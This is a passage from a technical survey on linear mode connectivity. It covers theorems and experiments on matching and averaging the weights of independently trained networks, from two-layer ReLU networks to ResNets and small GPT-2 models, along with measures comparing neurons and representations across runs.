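for some positive constant c. This is the cell argument from the kernel regime, squared. Halving the bound takes 2^(d/2) times the width, which is 32 times for 10 inputs. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it is about 10¹¹⁸ times. (The inputs don't quite vary in all 784 directions, since some pixels at the edge are always black.)

The lower bound applies to the distance between matched neurons, not to the loss barrier. Neurons can be far from the ones they are matched with while their errors cancel in the output, so a poor match doesn't by itself prove that a barrier exists. Still, Ferbach and colleagues point out that Ainsworth and colleagues found barriers between reordered networks before training, and that these barriers disappeared only after enough SGD steps. If training makes networks easier to match, a theory based on random weights doesn't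 account for that effect.

### Why low-dimensional weights would match better

One possible explanation is that training concentrates the weights near a space with far fewer than d dimensions. If the neurons lie in a k-dimensional space, the cells they occupy have side p^(−1/k), and k replaces d in the rates. With k = 10, halving the squared distance takes 32 times the width, even if the inputs are images with 784 pixels.

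Ferbach and colleagues doubt that trained weights lie exactly in such a space, so they analyse weights that lie near one. If the spread in the remaining directions is, up to a constant factor, η times the spread within the space, the faster rate holds until the width reaches about η^(−k). Beyond that, the distances between matched neurons are so small that the remaining directions matter. With k = 5 and η = 0.1, this happens at a width of about 100,000. For deep networks, their theorem still requires widths that grow recursively, though more slowly. They can remove this growth only with an extra assumption about how errors pass from layer to layer.

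This explanation requires feature learning. In the kernel regime, the hidden weights keep nearly all of their random spread in every direction, whatever the task. When the weights move further, they can line up with the few directions that matter for the labels, and if they started small, little of the random spread remains in the other directions.

Ferbach and colleagues looked for this effect in networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on MNIST with SGD. They measured the approximate dimension of a matrix S of weights or activations as (tr S)²/tr(S²), which equals k if S has k equal eigenvalues and the rest are zero. Across learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, a lower dimension mostly went with a smaller barrier. The pattern was less clear at the highest rate, and they found the results with the Adam optimiser too unclear to report. Changing the learning rate also changes many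 other things, so this correlation is only modest support for the explanation.

### A case in which the dimension drops out

*Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu, 2025) studies a case where the learned weights are as concentrated as possible. The teacher is a sum of M ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and the student is a sum of p ReLU neurons. The loss is averaged over all inputs on a sphere. If the student has at least M neurons and reaches zero loss, each of its neurons must be zero or point in exactly the same direction as one of the teacher's neurons. The lengths of the student neurons that share a teacher neuron's direction add up to 1. The student's nonzero neurons therefore point in only M directions, however wide the student is.

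Averaging two neurons of the same type gives another of that type, which causes no error. Neurons cause a barrier only when one network has more of some type than the other. Zhan and colleagues assume that each type gets one neuron and that the remaining p − M neurons join types at random. For large M, their formula gives these shares of neurons without a partner of the same type:

| Student width | Neurons without a partner |
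|---|---|
| M | 0% |
| 2M | 26% |
| 4M | 24% |
| 10M | 17% |
| 100M | 6% |

Their theorem predicts that the match is worst at a width of 2M when M is large. Evaluating the formula numerically gives a width closer to 2.3M, but the curve is almost flat there.

As the student widens, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and falls again, which Zhan and colleagues call double descent. A student with fewer than M neurons can't copy the whole teacher, so two runs may copy different parts of it. This source of mismatch disappears as the width approaches M, and at M the barrier is zero. The barrier then rises to a peak near 2M, as surplus neurons settle on different types in different runs, and falls again towards zero. In simulations with a teacher of 6 neurons, the peak was at 12.

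Zhan and colleagues prove that the barrier shrinks at least as fast as p^(−1/2) for very wide students, whatever the input dimension. The dimension doesn't matter because, as in the wide XOR network, only the number of neurons of each type has to agree between runs, and random counts agree to within about √p. The lower bound of Ferbach and colleagues doesn't apply, because it requires neurons that spread out in every direction. The true rate may well be faster than p^(−1/2). In the XOR example, the share of mismatched pairs falls like p^(−1/2), but the squared loss squares the resulting error, so the barrier falls like 1/p.

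The theorem assumes that neurons are assigned to types at random and doesn't derive this from training. In simulations, the assumption held at small learning rates. At large ones, some neurons shrank to zero length, which lowered the barrier because a surplus neuron of zero length doesn't add to it. The proof also assumes that the matched neurons account for the same share of the total length in every type.

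Actual runs may not match these predictions. Xu and Du proved that training finishes slowly, so it may stop well before surplus neurons point exactly along their teacher neurons. The zero barrier at width M applies only when both runs succeed, and in simulations by Huang and colleagues, most students of the teacher's width failed.

Zhan and colleagues present their peak as an explanation of the one Entezari and colleagues observed, but the two don't quite correspond. The observed peak was in barriers without reordering, and it came at about the width a network needed to fit its training data. In the theory, the peak comes at width 2M, although the student can already fit everything at width M.

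### Curved paths of low loss

A weaker form of connection allows the path between two networks to bend. Several theorems guarantee such paths, usually by using spare neurons.

Kuditipudi and colleagues showed in 2019 that low-loss paths exist between dropout-stable networks. A network is dropout-stable if deleting at least half of the neurons in each layer and rescaling the rest barely reduces its performance. In a two-layer network, the path first moves all of the output weight onto a half of the neurons that works almost as well alone. The other neurons then have no effect on the output, so their hidden weights can change freely to match those of a similarly sufficient half of the second network. Next, the output weight moves to these copies, so the original half can change to match the second network's remaining weights. The loss stays low while the output weights move because it is convex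 in them.

Shevchenko and Mondelli proved in 2020 that wide two-layer networks trained with SGD in the mean-field limit are dropout-stable, meaning that removing half the neurons and rescaling the rest barely changes the loss. This is consistent with treating neurons as draws from one distribution, because half of a large sample still approximates that distribution well. They didn't need to reorder the neurons before connecting two networks by a low-loss path, because idle neurons can be moved to the required positions along the path.

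*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) gives explicit rates for the decay of the loss barrier between any two settings of the weights whose loss is below some level, whether or not training would reach them. The networks have one hidden layer, each neuron's hidden weights have length at most 1, and the loss includes a penalty on the output weights. The error part of the loss must be convex and have a bounded slope, which allows cross-entropy but excludes the squared loss.

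The construction builds on an idea by Freeman and Bruna. In a wide network, some neurons must point in nearly the same direction, because the sphere of possible directions doesn't have room for all of them to be far apart. Merging a cluster of these neurons into one changes the output only slightly and frees the others. Along the path, the free neurons then become a small network with a low loss, and the output weight shifts onto it. The same steps work from the other end, so both halves of the path meet at this small network.

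For d ≥ 2 inputs, the loss on such a path rises above a fixed level by at most order p^(−1/(d−1)), if that level is above the best loss possible at any width. Closer to the optimum, the small network has to grow with p to be good enough, and the bound weakens to p^(−1/(d+1)). With a single input, four neurons are enough to connect any two settings by a path that never exceeds the level, as long as the level is above the best possible loss.

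Baturin tested 720 pairs of trained networks with one, two or four inputs and 16 to 128 neurons. Along the paths found by the better of two methods, the loss never exceeded the chosen level by more than 0.000017. Along straight lines between the networks, without reordering their neurons, the median upper bound on the excess was 0.048.

The table compares how much wider a network has to be to halve each bound:

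| Bound | Rate | 10 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entezari and colleagues: output error, random two-layer networks | p^(−1/(2d+4)) | 17 million times | 10⁴⁷³ times |
| Ferbach and colleagues: output error, random two-layer networks | p^(−1/d) | 1,024 times | 10²³⁶ times |
| Ferbach and colleagues: lower bound on squared distance between neurons | p^(−2/d) | 32 times | 10¹¹⁸ times |
| Zhan and colleagues: barrier in the teacher–student case | p^(−1/2) | 4 times | 4 times |
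| Baturin: curved path at a fixed loss level | p^(−1/(d−1)) | 512 times | 10²³⁶ times |

A curved path between two networks is weak evidence that they are alike. Baturin's theorem guarantees such a path even between networks that compute quite different functions, as long as both have a low enough loss. The path takes one network apart and rebuilds it as the other.

### Whether the argument for easy training carries over

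The NTK argument for easy training extends to matching only for outputs. It guarantees that two runs agree on the training inputs, because both fit the labels. If both networks output zero at initialization, the runs also agree on other inputs. The proof relies on the weights moving only slightly, which is an obstacle to matching neurons and to low loss barriers between the runs, because each run stays close to its own random start.

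The argument applies only near each network's starting weights. For networks with 10 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and standard normal starting weights, the hidden weights of two random starts are about 447 apart. Training moves each network's full weight vector a distance of about 1. Even after the hidden units of one network are reordered to best match the other, the networks are still about 40 apart, ignoring constants.

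The linear approximation behind the proof holds near one starting point, and the midpoint between two runs is far outside that region. Sutherland's bound on the approximation error is proportional to the squared distance from the start, divided by √p. After the best reordering of neurons, the squared distance is about p^(1−2/d), so the bound is of order p^(1/2−2/d), which grows with the network's width when the number of inputs, d, is greater than four. The theorem of Entezari and colleagues shows that the actual error at the midpoint can still vanish for random networks, because output weights with opposite signs let the neurons' errors cancel. A bound based only on distance doesn't reflect this cancellation.

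In the kernel regime, two runs that share their starting weights and differ only in the order of examples both stay within a distance of about 1 from those weights. The network is almost linear in its weights there, and the squared loss of a linear model is convex, so the loss has almost no barrier along the straight line between the two runs' final weights. Their neurons are already in the same order because the runs start from the same weights.

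## Experiments that average the weights of independently trained networks

The theorems about reordering neurons require enormous widths or assume an independence between neurons that nobody has proved for trained deep networks. A more direct test is to train two networks from different random starts, average their weights and measure the averaged network's loss. The main obstacle is the order of the neurons. There are far too many possible orders to try them all, so the experiments depend on methods that find a good one.

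### Matching by activations and by weights

Activation matching pairs units that respond alike. Run the same inputs through both networks and, for a hidden layer of n units, fill in an n × n table S. The entry S_ij adds up, over all inputs, the activation of unit i in network A times the activation of unit j in network B. Reordering B's units does not change the total size of their activations, so minimising the mismatch amounts to choosing n entries of the table, one in each row and column, with the largest total:

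$$\min_{P} \sum_x \| z_A(x) - P z_B(x) \|^2 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} S_{i,\pi(i)}.$$

This is the linear assignment problem. Picking the largest entry first can give a poor answer. In the table

$$S = \begin{bmatrix} 9 & 8 \\ 8 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

starting with the 9 forces the choice of the 1, for a total of 10, while the other assignment gives 16. Standard algorithms find the exact optimum in roughly n³ operations, and each layer is a separate problem.

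Weight matching uses no data. It looks for the order of B's units that brings B's complete list of weights as close as possible to A's. For a network with two hidden layers, that means maximising

$$\langle W_1^A, P_1 W_1^B \rangle + \langle W_2^A, P_2 W_2^B P_1^{\top} \rangle + \langle W_3^A, W_3^B P_2^{\top} \rangle,$$

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the results. The middle term contains both permutations, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of the other. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for two or more hidden layers, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their approximate method holds all the permutations but one fixed. What remains is a linear assignment problem, in which the score for pairing two units measures how well both their incoming and their outgoing weights agree. The algorithm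 solves it, moves to another layer, and stops when no layer changes any more.

The algorithm took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, and about three minutes for the widest residual network tested. When given a copy of a network with its units shuffled, it recovered their original order exactly in three or four passes. On ImageNet, repeated passes raised the averaged network's accuracy from about 7% after the first pass to 51% after the algorithm had converged.

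Ainsworth and colleagues also tried a third method, which adjusts the permutation with gradient steps that directly lower the loss of the averaged network. It gave the lowest barriers, but it took much more computation, and the improvement over the other two methods was fairly small.

### Barriers in wider image classifiers

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier between independently trained networks. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, and matched the weights of each pair. A barrier remained at the usual width, but it shrank as the networks widened and reached zero at 32 times that width. This was the first zero barrier between independently trained residual networks on a dataset of that difficulty. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier between two standard 50-layer residual networks by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues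 expected wider networks to remove the rest.

Finding one good permutation proves that two networks are connected, but failing to find one proves little, because the search method is approximate and there are far too many permutations to check them all. The barriers between narrow networks may therefore be real, or the search may have missed a better permutation. The narrow networks did have similar training curves, so networks can progress similarly during training without having a low barrier between them.

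Matching depended on more than width. It failed for fully connected MNIST networks trained by SGD with too low a learning rate, or by Adam with too high a one. It also failed for VGG networks on MNIST and for ConvNeXt, a convolutional architecture whose design allows unusually few ways to reorder its channels.

Two networks can even compute the same function without any order of neurons connecting them. In an example that Ainsworth and colleagues constructed, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and a point belongs to the positive class if x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Both networks have two hidden layers of two ReLU units, and both output

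$$f(x) = -\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, -x_2),$$

which is zero on the positive class and negative elsewhere. Network A applies the cut-off for x₂ in its first layer and the cut-off for x₁ in its second, while B does the reverse. B's hidden units have four possible orders. With two of them, the averaged network outputs −1 for every input. With the other two it outputs −max(0, x₁ − x₂), so it only checks which coordinate is larger. In all four cases it misclassifies a quarter of the square.

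The low barriers in the experiments must therefore come partly from the training procedure, which seems to avoid such pairs.

### Lost variance and its repair

Some of the damage from averaging has a simpler cause, which is that the signals vary less from image to image. In the first layer, the input to an averaged unit is the average of the inputs to the two original units. If each of these has variance 1 across the images and their correlation is ρ, the average has variance (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.75 for ρ = 0.5. Later layers receive weaker signals and weaken them further. Ten layers that each kept 75% of the variance would leave about 6% of it.

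Jordan and colleagues showed in 2022 that averaged networks lose variance in this way, and that renormalising the activations restores it. The loss is most harmful in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using a mean and variance stored during training. After averaging, these stored values no longer match the activations. Ainsworth and colleagues recalculated them for their averaged ImageNet networks, as Jordan and colleagues had suggested. This correction doesn't train the weights further, but it does use data, so the resulting barriers don't depend on the averaged weights alone. Ainsworth and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks needed no correction because they used layer normalisation, which calculates its statistics afresh for each input.

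### Permutations applied to untrained networks

When Ainsworth and colleagues matched networks early in training, a barrier remained. Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, matched networks after training instead. They trained pairs of fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and used permutations to match their activations, which removed the barrier in wide networks. They then applied the same permutations to the networks' initial weights and averaged those. The averaged network classified images well above chance, although it had never been trained. Averaging more than two sets of initial weights improved it further.

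An untrained network normally performs at chance, so the information about the labels must have come from the choice of permutation. That choice can carry a lot of information. In a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, the size of one that Benzing and colleagues used, the units can be ordered within their layers in about 10¹¹⁷⁸⁸ ways. Benzing and colleagues could also find suitable permutations without training either network, by choosing an order in which moving from one set of starting weights towards the other lowers the loss.

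In convolutional networks, by contrast, the averaged starting weights did not perform notably above chance, and a barrier between the trained networks usually remained after matching, even when the networks were wide. The barrier grew with the learning rate and was largest near the rates at which training becomes unstable. Benzing and colleagues concluded that SGD with a large learning rate finds solutions that differ by more than the order of their neurons. They looked for the same effect in fully connected networks and did not find it.

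Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, followed larger networks through training. A single permutation, computed from the trained networks, lowered the barrier between the partly trained networks at each corresponding step. But permutations computed from the starting weights did not lower the barrier after training, possibly because weight matching relies mostly on large weights, which the researchers found appear later in training.

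### Averaging without any matching

Ito and colleagues found that width helps even when networks are not matched, so its benefit does not come only from offering more permutations to choose from. They widened fully connected networks and VGG-11 by a factor of 16, and ResNet-20 by a factor of 32, then averaged three pairs of each with and without weight matching. The table gives the barriers at the midpoint, with accuracy in percentage points.

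| Network and data | Accuracy barrier, no matching | Accuracy barrier, weight matching | Loss barrier, no matching | Loss barrier, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

In three of the four cases, the matched networks did worse on average. This is weak evidence that matching does harm, because there were only three pairs and their results varied widely. Ito and colleagues also report that matching tends to lower the barrier across the range of widths. The matched ResNet-20 networks still had a clear barrier at 32 times the usual width, where Ainsworth and colleagues had found none. Ito and colleagues trained their networks differently, with batch normalisation instead of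 layer normalisation and weight decay six times as strong.

The loss barriers in the table are low only after temperature calibration, which divides all the logits by one constant before the network converts them into probabilities. Calibration doesn't change which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. Ito and colleagues fitted the constant on a fifth of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. Without calibration, the averaged networks had a loss well above that of the originals.

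In a further test, they randomly reordered the units of both networks before averaging, and the wide networks kept their high accuracy. This adds little evidence, because when the starting weights are independent random draws, the units of two runs are already in random order relative to each other.

### Why the two networks do not interfere

The explanation that Ito and colleagues propose is that an averaged network can contain both originals, each running almost undisturbed by the other. Suppose a layer of the averaged network outputs half the sum of the original activations, ½(z_A + z_B). The next weight matrix is ½(W_A + W_B), and their product is

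$$\tfrac14 \big( W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A \big).$$

The last two terms are interference, since each applies one network's weights to the other's activations. If both are close to zero, a condition Ito and colleagues call reciprocal orthogonality, only the two original signals remain. The ReLU must also act on the two signals separately, so that max(0, u + v) is close to max(0, u) + max(0, v). The two are equal for any unit in which one of the signals is zero.

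Both conditions are easier to meet when the weight matrices have low rank, meaning that they respond to and produce only a few independent patterns. In the wide networks of Ito and colleagues, most units had activity close to zero, and the two networks rarely shared important units. If each network relies on 100 random units per layer, the two will share about 20 in a layer of 512 units and about one in a layer of 8,192.

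Each layer also halves the combined signal again, so the averaged network needs calibration. A bias-free network with four weight matrices outputs one sixteenth of the summed logits, or one eighth of their average. Suppose there are two classes, and both original networks give the right class a logit 8 higher than the other. The averaged network then gives it a logit only 1 higher. Its answer is still right, but the probability of the right class falls from 99.97% to 73%. Multiplying the logits by 8 undoes this. In VGG-11 and ResNet-20, batch normalisation prevents most of the shrinkage.

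The measurements support this account. The interference terms shrank relative to the signals as width grew. In the widest networks, the averaged network's logits pointed in almost the same direction as the sum of the original networks' logits, so it behaved like an ensemble, a set of networks whose outputs are averaged. Ito and colleagues also tested whether wide networks tolerate any change to their weights. In moderately wide networks, a random change as large as the distance between two trained networks did almost no harm. But it also left the hidden activations nearly unchanged, whereas two trained networks have quite different activations. General tolerance would not explain the shrinking outputs either.

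The effect depends on strong weight decay, which encourages low-rank weights. When Ito and colleagues reduced the decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned between pairs of VGG-11 networks and between pairs of ResNet-20 networks, and both the interference and the ReLU condition got worse. A sentence in the paper's appendix states the opposite trend, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The effect also depends on the optimiser. With Sophia, which uses curvature as well as gradients, barriers fell as width increased but stayed clearly above zero in every case except MNIST. Ito and colleagues did not retune the settings for Sophia, so a different learning rate or stronger decay might have lowered the barriers further.

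Low barriers can thus arise in two ways. Weight matching makes the two sets of weights similar, so their average is close to both. Without matching, averaging works because the two sets of weights are so different that they hardly interact.

### Choosing an order that keeps the networks apart

If interference is the problem, one can look for an order of units that reduces it. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, choose the permutation P of each layer to minimise

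$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \| W_A P z_B \|^2 + \| W_B P^{\top} z_A \|^2 \Big],$$

where W_A and W_B are the weights of the next layer. P appears twice in each squared term, which makes this a quadratic assignment problem, much harder than the linear one. The method solves an easier version in which P may mix units in fractional amounts, and then rounds the answer to a permutation. A variant uses only the weights and no data.

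The table gives test accuracy at the midpoint. Except in the last row, the networks are much narrower than those in the 2025 experiments. The final column gives results for the version of the method that needs data.

| Network and data | Originals | No matching | Weight matching | Least interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 512 units, MNIST | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Fully connected, 512 units, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
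| VGG-11, usual width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, twice as wide, CIFAR-100 | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-20, 32 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

Except on MNIST, keeping the networks apart worked better than making them similar. VGG-11 needed no extra width on CIFAR-10. The barriers that remain between narrow networks after weight matching therefore don't show that those networks are unconnected.

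### Bayesian networks with connected means

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks sampled from these distributions. Averaging two Bayesian networks gives each weight a new mean and a new spread. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, trained Bayesian versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and averaged them without matching. As width grew, the barrier fell for the network that uses only the mean weights but stayed large for the Bayesian predictions.

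The lack of interference explains the difference. The averaged weight matrix passes each original signal at half strength, so the layer's output has a quarter of the usual energy relative to its input. The random spread of the weights hardly changes and adds the same amount of noise as before, so the noise energy is four times as large relative to the signal. The measured ratio was close to four at 16 and 32 times the usual width. At these widths, sampling the weights reduced the midpoint's accuracy by about 54 percentage points more than it reduced the original networks' accuracy.

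Four times the noise energy is twice the amplitude, so Ryum and Kang halved the spread at the midpoint and reduced it less elsewhere on the line. This removed most of the barrier that remained after calibration. At 32 times the usual width, the barrier without calibration fell from 1.59 to 0.72. A low barrier between two sets of weights is thus weak evidence about the weights around the line, because the midpoint can perform well and still be much more sensitive to noise than either end.

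### Attention layers and language models

Transformers have more symmetries than the order of their neurons. An attention head calculates its score for tokens x and x′ as x W_Q W_Kᵀ x′ᵀ, where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and each token is a row vector. For any invertible matrix U, replacing W_Q with W_Q U and W_K with W_K (U⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every score unchanged, since

$$W_Q\, U\, U^{-1}\, W_K^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}.$$

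Two heads can therefore do the same thing even though their weights look unrelated and no reordering will make them match. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out how the freedom to choose U depends on the way a model represents word order. Adding a position vector to each token leaves this freedom intact. Rotary encoding, which many recent language models use, places a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so U must commute with all these rotations. For a head of dimension 64, this reduces the number of free parameters in U from 4,096 to 64.

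Their alignment method pairs the heads by solving a linear assignment problem, then fits a U for each pair. In six-layer models that differed only in the first attention layer, this reduced the barrier to 7–12% of its size under plain averaging. Pairing the heads without fitting U reduced it to about 41–96%.

Those models shared most of their weights. When Tran and colleagues gave all the attention and feed-forward layers new random initial weights, they found low barriers only on small datasets. Barriers remained on ImageNet and on three language datasets (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word) with every order of attention heads and every random seed they tried. They suggest that larger datasets and models make the loss landscape too complex for low-barrier connections, but they acknowledge that a better alignment might exist.

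In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models of about 30 million parameters on five text datasets, and aligned independent runs with a method that also allows for rotations of the vectors passed between layers. After alignment, the straight-line barriers between runs were 0.26 to 0.45 nats with AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 with Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads each update evenly over the directions of a weight matrix. A barrier of 0.4 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about a third. When they trained one more set of weights as a bend in the path, the barriers fell to between 0.01 and 0.06. As with other curved paths, a low barrier on this path doesn't show that the two runs are alike.

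Zhang and colleagues also asked whether two optimisers lead to separate regions of low loss. AdamW bounds the size of each final weight, while Muon bounds how far each final weight matrix can stretch a vector. For two-layer ReLU networks, they proved that if the width is large enough, all the perfect solutions within either limit form a connected set. With only two hidden units, they constructed a case in which the loss reaches at least ½ on every path from the AdamW solutions to the Muon solutions. They found no such separation in the GPT-2 models, where the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 along a bent path from an AdamW model to a Muon model.

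The main experiments in both papers compare datasets, heads and optimisers rather than widths, so they don't show whether the barriers would disappear in a wide enough transformer, as they did in the image classifiers.

### What a low barrier leaves open

Almost all of this evidence concerns pairs of networks. Sharma and colleagues point out that matching pairs does not establish the common order of neurons that the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues requires. Reordering the neurons of networks B and C to match network A may still leave a barrier between B and C. To test this, Sharma and colleagues matched two networks to an unrelated third and measured the barrier between the two. Matching lowered the barrier, and more so in wider networks. They regard this as the first evidence that a common order might exist when networks are wide enough.

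A low barrier doesn't show that two networks give the same answers. Ainsworth and colleagues matched the units of five MNIST networks and averaged their weights. The averaged network had a test loss of 0.073, while the originals had losses between 0.111 and 0.153. The originals must have differed in more than the order of their units, because otherwise matching would have made them identical and averaging would have changed nothing. Test accuracy fell slightly, so part of the improvement in test loss probably came from less extreme probabilities. On the training images, the averaged network had an accuracy of 99.5%, compared with 100% for the originals.

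Wide networks can have low barriers between them even when their active units rarely coincide, so low barriers do not require similar neurons. In 2026, Ito and colleagues combined networks that had learned different tasks. They trained one ResNet-20 on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and another on the other five, using the same five output labels for both. They then ordered the hidden units to minimize interference between the networks and added the weights. (In a ReLU network without biases, adding the weights instead of averaging them only multiplies the outputs by a constant.) The combined network had 83.3% accuracy on the test images from both halves, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the two original networks. Weight matching did worse here than no matching. They also used their method to combine a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing,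 and the combined network's outputs were close to the sum of the two original networks' outputs.

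## Measurements of outputs, representations and neurons across runs

Researchers can run the same inputs through two networks and compare their outputs, whole hidden layers or single neurons. This compares the networks more directly than averaging their weights does.

### Comparing whole layers and comparing neurons

Let X hold one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the same for a second network. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

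$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\| Y^{\top} X \|_F^2}{\| X^{\top} X \|_F\, \| Y^{\top} Y \|_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced this measure for comparing networks. They showed that the same number comes from comparing XXᵀ with YYᵀ, the two tables of how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs.

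*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) compares two layers by matching individual neurons. It pairs the units of one layer with those of the other so that the average correlation within pairs is as high as possible, and uses that average as the measure.

The two measures can disagree completely. Take a layer of two units and four inputs, and let the second network have the same activations rotated by 45 degrees:

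$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Y = X \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt2} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \sqrt2 & 0 \\ 0 & -\sqrt2 \\ 0 & \sqrt2 \\ -\sqrt2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Rotation leaves the similarities between inputs unchanged, so CKA is exactly 1. But each unit of the second network is an equal mixture of the first network's two units, so the best pairing of units has an average correlation of only 0.71. If a rotation evenly mixes 256 uncorrelated units of equal variance, CKA is still 1 but the average correlation falls to 1/16.

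CKA also gives far more weight to the leading principal components, the patterns of activity that vary most across inputs. Suppose two layers, one from each network, both have one component with variance 10 and another with variance 1. CKA is 100/101, or 0.99, if the layers share only the large component, and 1/101, or 0.01, if they share only the small one.

### Neurons in wider image classifiers

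Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks from independent random starts, at widths from 1 to 32 times the usual size. After the best reordering of neurons, the barrier between the two networks fell as width grew, as in earlier experiments. The average correlation between paired neurons stayed nearly constant, so better-matched neurons can't be the reason the barrier fell.

Two further tests support this. The barrier also fell with width when the researchers did not reorder the neurons, provided that they recalculated the batch-normalisation statistics after averaging. And when they averaged a trained network with a random one with equally large weights, accuracy fell less in wider networks. They concluded that wide networks tolerate noise, and that each network in an averaged pair can act largely as noise added to the other. Ito and colleagues later averaged wide classifiers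 without matching their neurons and proposed a more specific mechanism. Neither explanation requires the neurons of the two networks to correspond.

Training did not improve the match either. Two untrained networks had a higher average correlation than two trained ones at all but the smallest widths. This may be because untrained units mostly respond to the strongest patterns in the images, such as overall brightness, which many units in both networks pick up. The result fits poorly with Ferbach and colleagues' suggestion that training makes neurons easier to match by concentrating their weights in a few directions.

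A correlation curve that stays flat up to 32 times the usual width is still consistent with the mean-field prediction that neurons eventually match. For activations scaled to variance 1, a correlation of ρ means a mean squared distance of 2(1 − ρ). If the neurons fill a k-dimensional region, this distance shrinks like p^(−2/k) as the width p grows, as in the matching theorems. With k = 100, a 32-fold increase in width shrinks it by only 7%, which would raise a correlation of 0.5 to 0.53. Brown and colleagues likewise inferred that practical networks are very far from the widths at which neurons would match.

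Although many different sets of neurons work well, a set of axes chosen at random works badly. In a network without activation functions, rotating a hidden layer does no harm because the next layer can undo the rotation. Brown and colleagues tested whether this also holds in a convolutional network trained to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Accuracy dropped substantially, and by more the deeper they went. It was about as low as when the same layers had random, untrained weights.

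Neurons match much better between runs when the second network reuses the first few blocks of the first one, frozen, and only its remaining layers are trained from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to raise the neuron correlation considerably in ConvNeXt networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers trained on ImageNet. It also became easier to attach the early layers of one network directly to the later layers of the other. A ResNet-20 with purely linear residual connections gave much the same results as an ordinary one, although Brown and colleagues had suspected that residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged, keep the axes aligned. Width also made little difference, as the neuron correlations were similar at four and eight times the usual width.

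### Architectures that assign features to neurons

Frozen blocks give every run a fixed part in common. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, worked out when a common fixed part is enough to put each feature on the same neuron in every run, which they call neuron identifiability. In an ordinary layer any neuron can take on any feature equally well, so the random start decides. They study layers with the weights

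$$W_{\text{eff}} = F + D \odot W,$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Training changes only W. The matrices F and D are the same in every run and never change. Where D is zero, the connection is not trainable.

With these fixed parts, a given neuron needs smaller trained weights for some features than for others, as measured by squared length. For example, let D be all ones, let two neurons have the fixed weights (3, 0) and (0, 3), and suppose the task requires neurons with total weights (3, 1) and (1, 3). If the two neurons take these totals in that order, their trained weights are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the squared lengths sum to 2. In the opposite order, the trained weights are (−2, 3) and (3, −2), and the sum is 26. Weight decay strongly favours the order with the smaller sum. Without the fixed weights, the sum is 20 in both orders.

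The data can cancel this advantage. If x₁ = x₂ for every input, only the sum of a neuron's weights matters. Both fixed vectors sum to 3, so the two neurons are interchangeable again. Neurons are easier to tell apart when the data vary in more directions, and harder when there are more of them. For m neurons and k-dimensional data, Bürgin and colleagues proved that the smallest gap between two neurons' fixed weights, counting only differences that the data reveal, is typically at least of order

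$$\sqrt{k}\; m^{-2/k}.$$

They tested the effect of dimension by training small networks with 64 hidden neurons on artificial data and averaging two pairs for each dimension, without reordering:

| Dimensions in the data | √k · m^(−2/k) | Training accuracy lost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
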